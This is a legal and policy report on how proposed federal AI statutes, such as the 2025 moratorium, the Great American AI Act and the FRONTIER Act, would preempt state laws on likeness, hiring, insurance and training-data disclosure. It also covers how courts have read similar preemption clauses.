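# Narrow state AI laws and broad federal preemption: which safeguards survive

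## How federal law overrides state law

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Congress and the fifty state legislatures can regulate the same businesses, and when their rules conflict, the federal rule prevails. Preemption is now central to American AI policy because the states have passed many AI laws and Congress has passed very few. According to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislatures, state lawmakers introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. Only a small fraction would have placed broad duties on AI developers, and most of the new laws deal with narrow problems such as deepfakes or fraud.

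Three kinds of narrow law make useful test cases because each covers a single use or industry. Likeness laws restrict digital replicas (realistic computer-made copies of a real person's voice or appearance) that the person has not agreed to. Hiring laws put duties on employers that use automated tools to screen or rank job applicants. Insurance laws limit how insurers may use algorithms and personal data to decide whom to cover and what to charge.

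The White House and parts of Congress want a general federal rule that would override state AI law, but no such statute is in force as of early December 2026. The main attempts of the past year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute", as Broadband Breakfast noted in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The leading House bill is still being revised. On December 2, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. Whether the three families of law would survive a federal statute therefore depends on wording Congress has not settled and on how courts would interpret it.

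### Express, field and conflict preemption

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it, even when their own state's law conflicts with it. The clause does not specify when federal and state law conflict, so the Supreme Court has worked that out case by case. *Federal Preemption* (2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress, groups those decisions by where a court finds the intent to displace state law.

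Express preemption rests on the words of a federal statute. For example, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier", so a state may not cap air fares. Litigation under such a clause is mostly about which state laws it covers. Congress often borrows phrases from older statutes, and courts tend to give a borrowed phrase the meaning it already had, so wording taken from pension or airline law could determine which state laws a federal AI statute overrides.

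Judges can infer preemption from a federal law's structure and purpose, even without an explicit statement in the text that it overrides state law. This implied preemption takes two main forms.

Field preemption applies when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that it leaves no room for state law. In 1941, for example, the Supreme Court barred Pennsylvania from running its own registration scheme for foreign nationals alongside the federal one. Because field preemption displaces even state laws that agree with federal law, the Court has been slow to find it. The Congressional Research Service notes that a detailed federal scheme is not enough, since Congress often writes intricate laws without intending to displace state law. The argument for field preemption of state AI laws is even weaker at present, because Congress has not enacted a comprehensive scheme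 that could occupy the field.

Conflict preemption looks at how the two laws work together, and courts apply two different tests.

Impossibility conflict arises when a party cannot obey both federal and state law. The Court's example is a federal law that forbids selling avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state law that forbids selling avocados with less than 8 percent. A seller could comply with both by not selling avocados, but the Court held in a case on generic drugs that this option does not remove the conflict, because otherwise almost nothing would count as impossible.

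Obstacle conflict arises when a party can obey both laws but the state law frustrates the purpose of the federal one. Massachusetts restricted its agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma, while Congress imposed more limited sanctions. A company could have obeyed both laws by staying out of Burma. The Supreme Court still struck down the state law in 2000, partly because it interfered with Congress's decision to apply only limited pressure.

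Impossibility is a demanding defence, and a company that could simply add a notice or run an extra test will seldom meet it. Obstacle conflict requires the company to prove less, but the judge must decide what Congress was trying to achieve and how badly the state law interferes. A federal AI statute with a broadly stated aim, such as a uniform national market, would give companies ample grounds to argue obstacle conflict. Justice Thomas has rejected obstacle preemption outright, arguing that it lets judges strike down state laws to serve goals found nowhere in the statute's text, and Justice Gorsuch has joined that criticism. According to the Congressional Research Service, theirs was still a minority view in 2023.

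These categories overlap, and a state law that survives one test can fail another. In particular, a preemption clause does not rule out implied preemption, so a state law that the clause does not cover can still be preempted because it conflicts with the rest of the statute.

### The presumption against preemption

When the intent of Congress is unclear, courts use a rule of thumb that favours the states. In *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp* (1947), a dispute over grain warehouses, the U.S. Supreme Court said courts should start from the assumption that a federal law leaves the states' historic police powers alone unless displacing them was "the clear and manifest purpose of Congress". Police powers are a state's general powers to govern for the health, safety and welfare of its people.

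The rule began in *Rice*, even though federal law won on most of the points in dispute. Congress had amended the federal warehouse statute in 1931 to replace dual state and federal regulation with exclusive federal regulation. The justices found that purpose clear enough to defeat claims under state law about unfair prices, unsafe elevators and the mixing of different grades of grain, even where the state standard was stricter. Claims survived on matters the federal statute did not address, such as state approval of construction contracts.

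State AI laws on likeness, hiring and insurance could all plausibly qualify for the presumption against preemption. States have long regulated personal injury and privacy, employment and the sale of insurance, and the use of a new technology does not obviously remove a subject from that tradition. How much the presumption would help is less certain. The Supreme Court has called it a cornerstone but has also decided several preemption cases without mentioning it. The Court has also been inconsistent on subjects with a long federal history, setting the presumption aside for shipping in 2000 and applying it to drug labels in 2009.

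The more serious doubt dates from 2016, when the Court suggested that the presumption does not apply in express preemption cases. Lower courts disagree about what the Court meant. The Congressional Research Service found that by 2023 at least four federal appeals courts had dropped the presumption wherever a statute contains a preemption clause, while another had kept it for areas that states have historically regulated. The presumption is therefore less dependable against a preemption clause, like those in AI preemption bills, than when Congress has written no such clause.

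### Savings clauses, floors and ceilings

Congress can also include a savings clause, which keeps named kinds of state law in force despite the rest of the statute. An AI bill might save state criminal law, for example, or all generally applicable laws. Generally applicable laws, such as bans on job discrimination, cover conduct whether or not AI is involved. The effect of a savings clause depends greatly on its specific words, according to a short explainer from Duke University (2022).

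Even a clear savings clause may not protect every state-law claim from preemption. Under the federal car-safety statute, complying with federal standards does not exempt a manufacturer from liability under common law, the law that judges develop through cases. In 2000 the Supreme Court accepted that this clause kept such claims outside the express preemption clause, but it still rejected a suit over a missing airbag because of obstacle conflict.

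Preemption clauses and savings clauses together determine whether a federal standard is a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling. The federal statute on electronic fund transfers sets a floor by treating a state law as consistent with it if the state law gives consumers more protection. Under the statute on real-estate settlements, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau makes this comparison, and it may not declare a state law inconsistent if it finds that the law protects consumers better.

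A ceiling is a federal rule that states may not exceed. The usual wording forbids state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, as the federal meat-inspection statute does for slaughterhouses. Under that wording, a stricter state rule is preempted even if a business could comply with both. A state rule that matches the federal one generally survives, and the state may let injured people sue for damages under it even where federal law would not.

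### Who has the power to preempt

Congress can preempt state law only within the limits of its other constitutional powers. The Constitution also restricts how Congress writes a preemption clause, because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. Many preemption clauses look like such orders ("no State shall enact or enforce..."), but the Supreme Court upholds them by reading them as grants of rights to private parties. Read this way, the airline statute gives carriers a federal right to set their own fares, so states cannot interfere with it.

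A federal agency can also preempt state law through regulations, but only with authority from Congress. *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (Better Balance, 2017) quotes a 1986 Supreme Court decision stating that an agency without this authority "literally has no power to act, let alone preempt" a valid state law. An agency that wants to displace a state AI law must therefore point to a statute that lets it regulate the subject, and cannot rely on the subject's national importance.

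An executive order can preempt state law only if it rests on valid authority from a statute or the president's own constitutional powers. Neither gives the president a general power to set aside state AI laws, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025). Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, directs federal officials to take steps against state laws, such as bringing lawsuits and withholding grants. The order does not purport to set aside state laws itself.

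### One state rule under four federal settings

The effect on a state law depends heavily on the choice Congress makes. Suppose, for example, that a state requires every company that offers its residents a chatbot to display a warning, at the start of each conversation and again every hour, that the user is talking to a machine whose answers may be wrong.

With no federal statute, the warning rule stands. To argue that it is preempted, a company would need to rely on some existing federal law. An executive order would not be enough, and neither would an agency's regulation unless Congress had given the agency power over the subject. The presumption against preemption would favour the state. The company might still raise separate constitutional objections, such as that the rule burdens interstate commerce. This is the legal position in December 2026.

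If Congress sets a floor, it requires a warning at the start of every conversation and lets states go further. A state rule that the warning be repeated every hour survives as an extra protection. In a second state, which requires only a line in the terms of service, companies must still give the federal warning. The difficult case is a third state that requires hourly warnings but none at the start, because its rule is stricter in one respect and laxer in another. Broadband Breakfast raises the same problem about the House bill now under revision, since someone must decide which state laws are "more protective". Keith reports that Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, would let ordinary conflict preemption settle direct disagreements of this kind. Companies in the third state would then probably show both warnings, since nothing prevents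 them from doing so.

Under a **ceiling**, Congress requires the same opening warning but forbids state requirements that add to it or differ from it. The state's requirement to repeat the warning every hour is preempted, even if compliance would cost little. The state's opening warning survives if its substance matches the federal one, and the state could still set its own damages for violations. This assumes the ceiling covers chatbot warnings. The version of the House bill that the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) summarised in July would bar new state obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk from the most advanced models. A ceiling limited to those obligations would not affect an ordinary consumer warning.

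**A moratorium.** Congress bars states from enforcing laws on AI for three years and puts no federal warning in their place. The state's whole rule is suspended, including the opening warning, so no law requires companies to give users one during that period. Congress considered a moratorium of this kind in 2025. According to LawAI, it would have displaced every state AI law that was not generally applicable and replaced them with "essentially nothing". If the moratorium exempted generally applicable laws, the state could still use its ordinary ban on deceptive trade practices against a company that passed its chatbot off as a person. But it would have to prove that the company misled people, which is much harder than showing that a warning was missing. After three years the state could enforce its warning rule again, unless Congress had extended the moratorium or enacted a federal rule.

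## The wording of proposed AI preemption clauses

Four parts of a federal AI statute's preemption clause determine how much state law it would displace: the subject it covers, the verb that ties a state law to that subject, the exceptions, and how long the preemption lasts. For example, a clause against state laws regulating "automated decision systems" would cover a rule that employers must audit their hiring software, but a clause against laws regulating the development of AI models might not. The House proposals narrowed considerably between May 2025 and November 2026, although the latest version has no published text.

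### The 2025 moratorium

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget package the House passed in May 2025. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce.

The bill covered more than the word "AI" suggests. Its definition of an automated decision system included any process built on statistical modelling or data analytics that produces a score or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. Much of the software that ranks job applicants or prices insurance policies fits that description, including software not usually called AI. The verb "regulate" was also broad, since almost any legal duty regulates the thing it applies to. But the bill barred states only from enforcing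 such laws, so they could have kept passing AI laws to take effect after the ten years ended.

Most of the exceptions favoured the industry. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the moratorium exempted state laws that made AI easier to build or use, generally applicable laws that treated AI like other systems with comparable functions, and provisions that carried criminal penalties. A state could therefore have prosecuted the maker of a sexual deepfake under a criminal statute and kept its general ban on job discrimination. The moratorium would have blocked its attorney general from bringing a civil case under a statute written specifically for AI copies of voices, and would also have blocked a special duty to test hiring software for bias.

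The Senate could not copy this text because a budget bill of this kind can pass by a simple majority only if its provisions concern spending or revenue, and a bare ban on state laws concerns neither. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, instead made the ban a condition of federal funding. A state that took a share of a new $500 million fund for broadband and AI infrastructure would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws, but it could have declined the money and kept enforcing them.

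At the end of June 2025, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed on a milder version. It shortened the preemption period from ten years to five and named several kinds of state law that could continue, including laws on child online safety, rights of publicity and the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Blackburn had reason to insist on the last of these because Tennessee had passed a law on AI voice copies the year before.

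The likeness exception gave less protection than the list implied. It treated the named subjects as examples of generally applicable law, and a statute written for AI replicas is arguably not generally applicable. It also protected state laws only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, so a company accused of copying a singer's voice could have argued that the burden was undue. Blackburn withdrew her support within about a day. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) counts this defeat among the industry's main setbacks. Cruz himself voted for removal after the deal collapsed, so the margin overstates how many senators oppose preemption in every form.

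### What the White House asked Congress for

In November 2025, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Executive Order 14365 followed in December. The order sets lawsuits and funding conditions in motion, and its Section 8 directs two presidential advisers to draft a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal framework that would preempt state AI laws in conflict with the order's policy.

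Section 8 also bars the advisers from recommending preemption of otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on most matters of data-centre and computing infrastructure, or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The advisers may add other subjects to this list, which does not include likeness, hiring or insurance. These exceptions do not by themselves protect any state law, because they restrict only what the advisers ask Congress for, and Congress can write a narrower or wider clause.

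In recommendations published on March 20, 2026, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted by Broadband Breakfast. It wanted Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers for what other people do with their models. States would keep their zoning powers, control over their own use of AI, and their generally applicable laws, including those on fraud and consumer protection.

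The White House suggested that Congress consider a federal protection against the unauthorised distribution or commercial use of AI-made replicas of a person's voice or appearance, with exceptions for parody, satire and news reporting. The NO FAKES Act, a pending federal bill, would create such a right. A federal right could help performers in states that have no likeness law, but it could also displace stronger state laws, depending on the preemption clause in the law that creates it.

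Hiring and insurance laws are more vulnerable to preemption under the framework. A bar on regulating AI development would mostly not affect them, because they govern the use of AI. But the White House also objected to state laws that unduly burden the use of AI for something that would be lawful without it. Screening job applications by hand is lawful, so an employer could argue that a mandatory bias audit is such a burden. The framework offers recommendations without statutory text, so it is unclear who would decide when a burden is undue.

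### Section 121 of the Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Unlike the moratorium, it paired preemption with federal rules. Developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, would have to publish safety information and report serious incidents. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed auditors.

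Section 121 of the draft would bar states from establishing, continuing in effect or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". A ban on enforcement alone might still have allowed private people to sue under a state law, since a private plaintiff is not the state. The added ban on continuing a law in effect removes that argument, and the ban on establishing one stops states from passing laws in advance to take effect when the federal bar ends.

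The subject, by contrast, is much narrower than in 2025. The draft confines "development" to a developer's work on a model before deployment, such as setting training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and judging whether it is safe enough to release. Section 121 therefore separates development laws, which govern how a company builds a model, from deployment laws, which govern how it offers or uses an AI system. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists exceptions for laws on AI use or deployment, laws of general applicability, and common law remedies such as a negligence suit.

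The draft's preemption clause covers more developers than its federal duties do. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft's requirements will not apply to most companies that merely use AI, because they fall mainly on frontier developers. Section 121, however, protects the developer of "any" model. A small firm that trains its own system to rank job applicants would have none of the frontier duties, yet states could not specifically regulate how it trains that system.

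Lawyers disagree about how many state laws this would displace. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), DLA Piper expects many to remain unaffected, including laws on companion chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum is less sure, because many state laws do not separate development from deployment. A law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but one that requires a company to change how it trains or tests the model before release might not.

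*How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposes the clause, takes the same difficulty further. Developers control the training data and the safety techniques, so a biased model usually has to be corrected during development. On this view, a state that can regulate only deployment can punish an employer for using a biased tool but cannot require the developer to fix it. The objection is persuasive for hiring and insurance, where the buyer often cannot inspect how a tool works. It is less persuasive where a state can make buyers test a tool and stop using it if it fails, since buyers would then demand better tools.

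The dispute centres on the phrase "specifically regulating", which no existing federal preemption statute uses. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers it narrower than "relating to", which can cover any state law connected to the subject, but wider than "expressly regulates", the phrase in the federal statute on spam email, which covers only laws that regulate the subject on their face. Bullock predicts that courts would look at what a law does as well as how a state labels it. A law would then be preempted if it mainly regulates AI development, or if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they develop models.

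On that reading, Bullock thinks section 121 would almost certainly preempt several laws that are close to the three families but do not address catastrophic risk. These are Texas's ban on developing an AI system with the intention of producing illegal deepfakes, California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making, and Colorado's SB 189, which replaced the state's contested law on algorithmic bias with lighter duties.

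A reply, *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, argues that Bullock ignores the word "specifically" when he describes the clause as preempting "all state laws regulating AI development". This textual objection has some merit. A duty on employers that happens to make vendors retrain their models affects development, but it is a stretch to say that it specifically regulates development. Courts try to give every word of a statute meaning, and a test based purely on effects would leave "specifically" with very little. Bullock's reading is stronger for laws that address developers directly. His list also has some support from the sponsors, who never confined the clause to catastrophic risk. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would preempt a California law on training-data disclosure and part of another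 on watermarking AI content.

### The FRONTIER Act and the change to a floor

Obernolte and Trahan then separated the frontier-safety rules from the rest of the draft and introduced them on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and no action since the House referred the bill to two committees. The new preemption clause, section 9(b), replaced the general reference to development with a list of subjects.

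The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would forbid any state to "adopt or enforce" a requirement that places "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in a "Covered Subject Area". The bill defines three such areas: disclosure of information about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers handle that risk, and reports of safety incidents to government. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident involving a frontier model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

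The list of exceptions is longer than it was in June. States keep their generally applicable laws, rules on the use or deployment of AI by deployers and users, laws protecting minors from harms caused by AI, and control over government purchases of AI. Section 9 drops the three-year limit and has no expiry date, but it covers a much narrower subject.

This version would leave the three families almost untouched, because consent to a voice copy, a bias audit of hiring software and a test of an insurer's pricing model have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The remaining danger for the states is loose drafting, most seriously the word "new". It could mean obligations that states adopt after the federal act, or ones that go beyond the federal obligations. If it refers to dates, existing state laws survive. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026)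 lists the clause's targets as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which came first. The sponsors therefore seem to have meant obligations beyond the federal ones, though a court that reads the text strictly might disagree.

The definition of incident reporting is also wider than the bill's purpose requires. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and does not tie every incident to catastrophic harm. The bill's definition of a developer includes any entity that trains a model for its own use. If an insurer trains a pricing model, and a state requires insurers to tell the insurance commissioner when someone steals such a model, the insurer could argue that section 9(b) preempts that duty. The state would answer that the definition's heading refers to "frontier AI" incidents and that Congress was not thinking of insurance pricing. The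 state probably has the better argument, but a few more words in the bill would prevent the dispute.

One exception lets states regulate deployers and users only if they impose no substantive obligations on developers over training, evaluation or release. This condition limits the exception and does not extend the ban, and a state law outside the three covered subjects needs no exception to survive. A hiring-software vendor could cite the condition as proof that Congress wanted states to leave developers alone altogether, but the argument would be weak.

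On November 19 Trahan released a new outline that turns section 9(b) into a floor, though the full text has not been published, according to Broadband Breakfast. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office in July, promised a "uniform national standard" that would prevent a patchwork of state regulations, which a floor cannot do because it lets states set stricter rules.

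The state frontier laws, like the hourly chatbot warning, are stricter than the federal text in some respects and laxer in others. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft gave developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while New York and Illinois required a report within 72 hours. The shorter state deadlines protect the public better. However, the draft covered incidents that had not yet caused any harm, which the state definitions generally did not. It left out models that deceive their developers, which the state definitions covered. A court comparing whole statutes would have to weigh these differences against each other, while a court comparing one provision at a time could keep the 72-hour deadline and also apply the wider federal definition. Congress could settle the matter by specifying that courts compare individual provisions, or by letting companies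 follow whichever deadline is shorter.

### The Senate draft and the Anthropic bill

Senate negotiators are working on a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises Reuters reporting that Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. The draft would override state AI laws, but as of mid-September the negotiators had published no text. People outside the talks cannot tell which laws it would override without seeing the clause's verb, subject and exceptions.

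Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had meanwhile been circulating its own bill in Congress. Politico published the bill on October 16. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

### California's AB 2013 under each clause

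These choices of wording could determine whether AB 2013, a California law in force since January 1, 2026, survives preemption. It requires companies that offer generative AI systems to Californians to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train those systems. The summary must cover, among other things, where the data came from, whether they include copyrighted works or personal information, and whether the company bought or licensed them. The law applies to developers of any size and does not prohibit any type of training data.

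| Proposal | Would AB 2013 survive? | Reason | Duration of the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | No | It places a documentation duty specifically on AI systems | 10 years |
| Senate compromise, June 2025 | Not if California took the money | The exceptions did not mention training data | 5 years |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Probably not | It concerns how companies develop models | None stated |
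| Great American AI Act, section 121 | Probably not | The sponsors named it as a law they would preempt | 3 years |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Almost certainly | Its disclosures do not concern catastrophic risk | No expiry in section 9 |
| FRONTIER Act with a floor | Almost certainly | It lies outside the covered subjects, and a floor would add further protection | Not yet published |

California could make a respectable case that AB 2013 survives section 121, despite the sponsors' position. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) lists AB 2013 as an example of a law that specifically regulates model development, and Bullock also thinks preemption is almost certain. But a company can comply by keeping records and publishing a summary, without changing how it trains its models. The duty also arises only when the company makes a system available to the public,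 and section 121 has an exception for laws on offering AI systems.

A company would reply that AB 2013 regulates a developer for what it did during development, and that no law could be more specific. The sponsors' list supports the company's reading, but it comes from a question-and-answer sheet from one member's office, and judges who rely mainly on the words of a statute may give it little weight. The dependable way for Congress to preempt AB 2013 is to name the law, or training-data disclosure, in the statute.

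The company would need a more strained argument under the FRONTIER Act. The bill covers disclosures about a model's training only where they relate to assessing, monitoring, communicating or mitigating catastrophic risk. A developer might argue that a summary of training data helps outsiders judge whether a model could assist with biological weapons. But California asks for the summary whether or not it bears on such a danger, and the state's categories, such as copyright and personal information, suggest other purposes.

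### Whether an expiry date would hold

Congress can extend temporary preemption or make it permanent, so a time limit may not return power to the states, although supporters can present it as a pause that ends if Congress does nothing further. In October 1998, the Internet Tax Freedom Act barred states for three years from taxing internet access and from putting multiple or discriminatory taxes on online commerce. Congress extended the moratorium in 2001, 2004 and 2007, renewed it for short periods in 2014 and 2015, and made it permanent in February 2016.

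The moratorium lapsed in November 2003, but this did little for the states because Congress made the December 2004 renewal retroactive. Congress had also initially let states that already taxed internet access in 1998 continue, but the 2016 statute ended that exception in mid-2020. A law that survives under a savings clause can therefore lose its protection later, when Congress renews the statute and the states have less leverage.

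The comparison is limited because ending the tax moratorium would have allowed a visible new charge on household internet bills, which few members of Congress wanted to defend. Letting AI preemption expire would impose no such charge. DLA Piper also notes that the Great American AI Act's federal transparency and audit duties would lapse after three years, as the preemption would. Companies would have to ask Congress to renew the preemption while safety advocates asked it to renew the duties, and either side could block the other. That makes routine renewal less likely than it was for the tax moratorium, although companies might instead seek an extension of the preemption alone.

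Section 121 would delay state legislation even if it expired on time. Bullock argues that its greatest harm would be to block laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as AI systems become more capable and their risks harder to deny. Because section 121 forbids states to establish such laws, legislatures would have to begin drafting and debating them after the third year. The 2025 moratorium, though broad, would have let them legislate in the meantime.

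### The case for and against one national rule

Supporters of uniform rules argue first that complying with many different state laws is costly. In November 2025, Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035.

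Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which Wagener attributes to faster adoption of AI. More than nine-tenths of the figure therefore depends on a chain of assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption, how much adoption raises productivity, and whether the gains produce taxable income. CCIA chose the assumptions about adoption and productivity itself, and no independent estimate supports them. The figure also covers only the federal budget, so it does not measure businesses' compliance costs.

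The same analysis counted 131 AI laws that states enacted in 2025, which is a better measure of the patchwork than the number of bills. More importantly, the $600 billion estimate is for preempting state AI laws in general, an approach Congress has moved away from. A clause like section 9(b) would leave nearly all of the 131 laws in force, so it could produce only a small part of any saving, even if every assumption behind the estimate were right.

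The state laws that section 9(b) targets are among the most similar to one another. California, New York and Illinois use similar definitions of frontier models and catastrophic risk, and Bullock describes their transparency provisions as substantially identical. Illinois adds outside audits, and the reporting deadlines differ, so companies face some duplicated work. But a developer that can train a frontier model has the resources to meet the strictest deadline in every state. Differences between state laws on hiring or insurance matter more to ordinary businesses, and the July bill would leave those differences in place.

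The sponsors of the June draft made a different case for national rules. DLA Piper quotes them as saying that "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." Bullock adds a practical reason. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them, and the audited companies choose and pay their auditors, who will compete to be undemanding. A federal department could license auditors, police conflicts of interest and revoke licences. These are good reasons for Congress to set a national standard, but they don't justify forbidding stricter state laws, because a federal floor would also protect people in every state and give a federal agency the same powers.

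State officials mostly reply that they act when Congress does not, and the record on AI supports them so far. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general from both parties urged congressional leaders to reject a ban on state AI laws, arguing that a fast-changing technology needs governments that can respond quickly. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, similarly told Roll Call, in discussing the June draft, that state lawmakers had been a "backstop for tech accountability" during two decades in which Congress had stalled.

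The industry has a fair point that a company cannot negotiate with fifty legislatures at once, and that losing in one state can determine the rules for products sold nationwide. CCIA opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a committee hearing in March 2026. In May it asked Governor Ned Lamont for a veto, warning of a fragmented regulatory environment, but he signed the bill. Each such defeat gives the industry more reason to prefer a federal ceiling to a floor.

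The change of Congress in January 2027 further weakens the case for a ceiling. H.R. 9925 will die with the current Congress unless it passes in the next few weeks, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release, and Trahan announced the floor sixteen days after the November election. A House bill that overrides stricter state laws now looks unlikely. A floor would still have to pass the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes and the negotiators' draft would override state law. It would then go to a president who has demanded a single federal standard. If the two chambers cannot agree, the existing state laws stay in force, with no new federal statute to preempt them.

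## How courts read broad preemption clauses and their exceptions

If Congress enacts a preemption clause for AI, judges will read it alongside older clauses with similar wording. Many of the leading cases come from transport and employment law, where companies and states have argued for more than thirty years over phrases such as "related to" and "with respect to".

### How much "related to" covers

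In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court read the phrase "related to" very broadly. An association of state attorneys general had written detailed guidelines on fare advertising, including how airlines should disclose the restrictions on cheap tickets. The guidelines explained how the attorneys general understood their states' ordinary bans on deceptive practices and created no new law. Texas threatened to sue airlines that ignored them. The airlines argued that the Airline Deregulation Act barred any state law "related to" their fares.

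The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 3 for the airlines. Justice Scalia used a definition from pension cases, under which a state law relates to fares if it has a connection with them or refers to them. Limits on advertising have such a connection because they make it harder for airlines to compete on price. Texas objected that its consumer law covered every business, not just airlines, but Scalia saw no sense in letting states do through a general law what they could not do through a specific one. Texas also relied on a savings clause that preserved existing legal remedies. The Court held that such a general clause could not override the specific ban on state laws relating to fares.

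On that reasoning, a federal statute preempting state laws "related to" AI could displace even a general ban on deception when a state used it against an AI company. The 2025 and 2026 House proposals avoid that phrase and, unlike the airline statute, exempt generally applicable laws.

*Rowe v. New Hampshire Motor Transport Association* (2008) concerned a 1994 trucking statute in which Congress had reused the airline wording. Maine wanted to stop children from ordering cigarettes for home delivery, so it required tobacco sellers to use delivery companies that checked the recipient's age. All nine justices agreed that the federal statute preempted this requirement, because the requirement dictated what services delivery companies must offer. The Court refused to recognise an exception for public health because Congress had listed the exceptions and public health was not among them. Under a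 similarly broad AI statute, a state could not save a law on voice copies or hiring software merely by showing that it served a good purpose.

The *Morales* majority accepted that some state laws, such as those against gambling, affect fares too remotely to be preempted. Congress can also narrow a clause by adding a second condition. The trucking clause, for example, covers state laws related to a carrier's prices, routes or services only "with respect to the transportation of property".

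Those extra words decided *Dan's City Used Cars v. Pelkey* (2013). A New Hampshire company towed Robert Pelkey's car and later traded it away. The justices held unanimously that he could sue, because his claims concerned the storage and disposal of the car after the tow had ended. The word "development" would limit section 121 of the Great American AI Act in much the same way. A company that misused a finished model could hardly claim protection under a clause about building one. But the end of development would be harder to identify than the end of a tow, because companies often keep retraining models after release.

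In 1997 Scalia wrote that applying literally the pension wording he had earlier borrowed was "doomed to failure" because "everything is related to everything else". Justice Kavanaugh quoted that passage in 2026, in a case about how widely to read an exception to the trucking clause.

### When an exception saves a state law

The Supreme Court's *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026) began when a truck in Illinois veered off course and hit Shawn Montgomery's stopped tractor-trailer, and he lost a leg. He sued the driver, the trucking company, and C.H. Robinson, the broker that had arranged the shipment. Federal regulators had given the trucking company a "conditional" safety rating after allegedly finding problems with its drivers' qualifications and hours, among other things. Montgomery argued that the broker was negligent to hire the company. Two lower courts held that the trucking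 statute preempted this claim.

On May 14, 2026, all nine justices agreed that the claim was not preempted. Justice Barrett's opinion assumed, without deciding, that the preemption clause covered the claim, but applied an exception that preserves "the safety regulatory authority of a State with respect to motor vehicles". Everyone in the case accepted that a state regulates safety partly through negligence law. Barrett read "with respect to" in its dictionary sense, "concerning", and reasoned that a duty to take care in choosing a trucking company concerns the trucks that will carry the goods.

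The broker, supported in part by the federal government, warned that this reading would make the exception so broad that little would remain preempted. Barrett replied that many state laws on prices and routes have nothing to do with safety and would still be preempted. The broker's stronger argument concerned a neighbouring provision, which bars states from regulating brokers' services within a single state and contains no safety exception. A broker can therefore face a negligence suit over a load that crosses a state line but not over one that stays within a state. The Supreme Court could not explain why Congress would want this difference, but it applied the text as written because it would not rewrite the statute.

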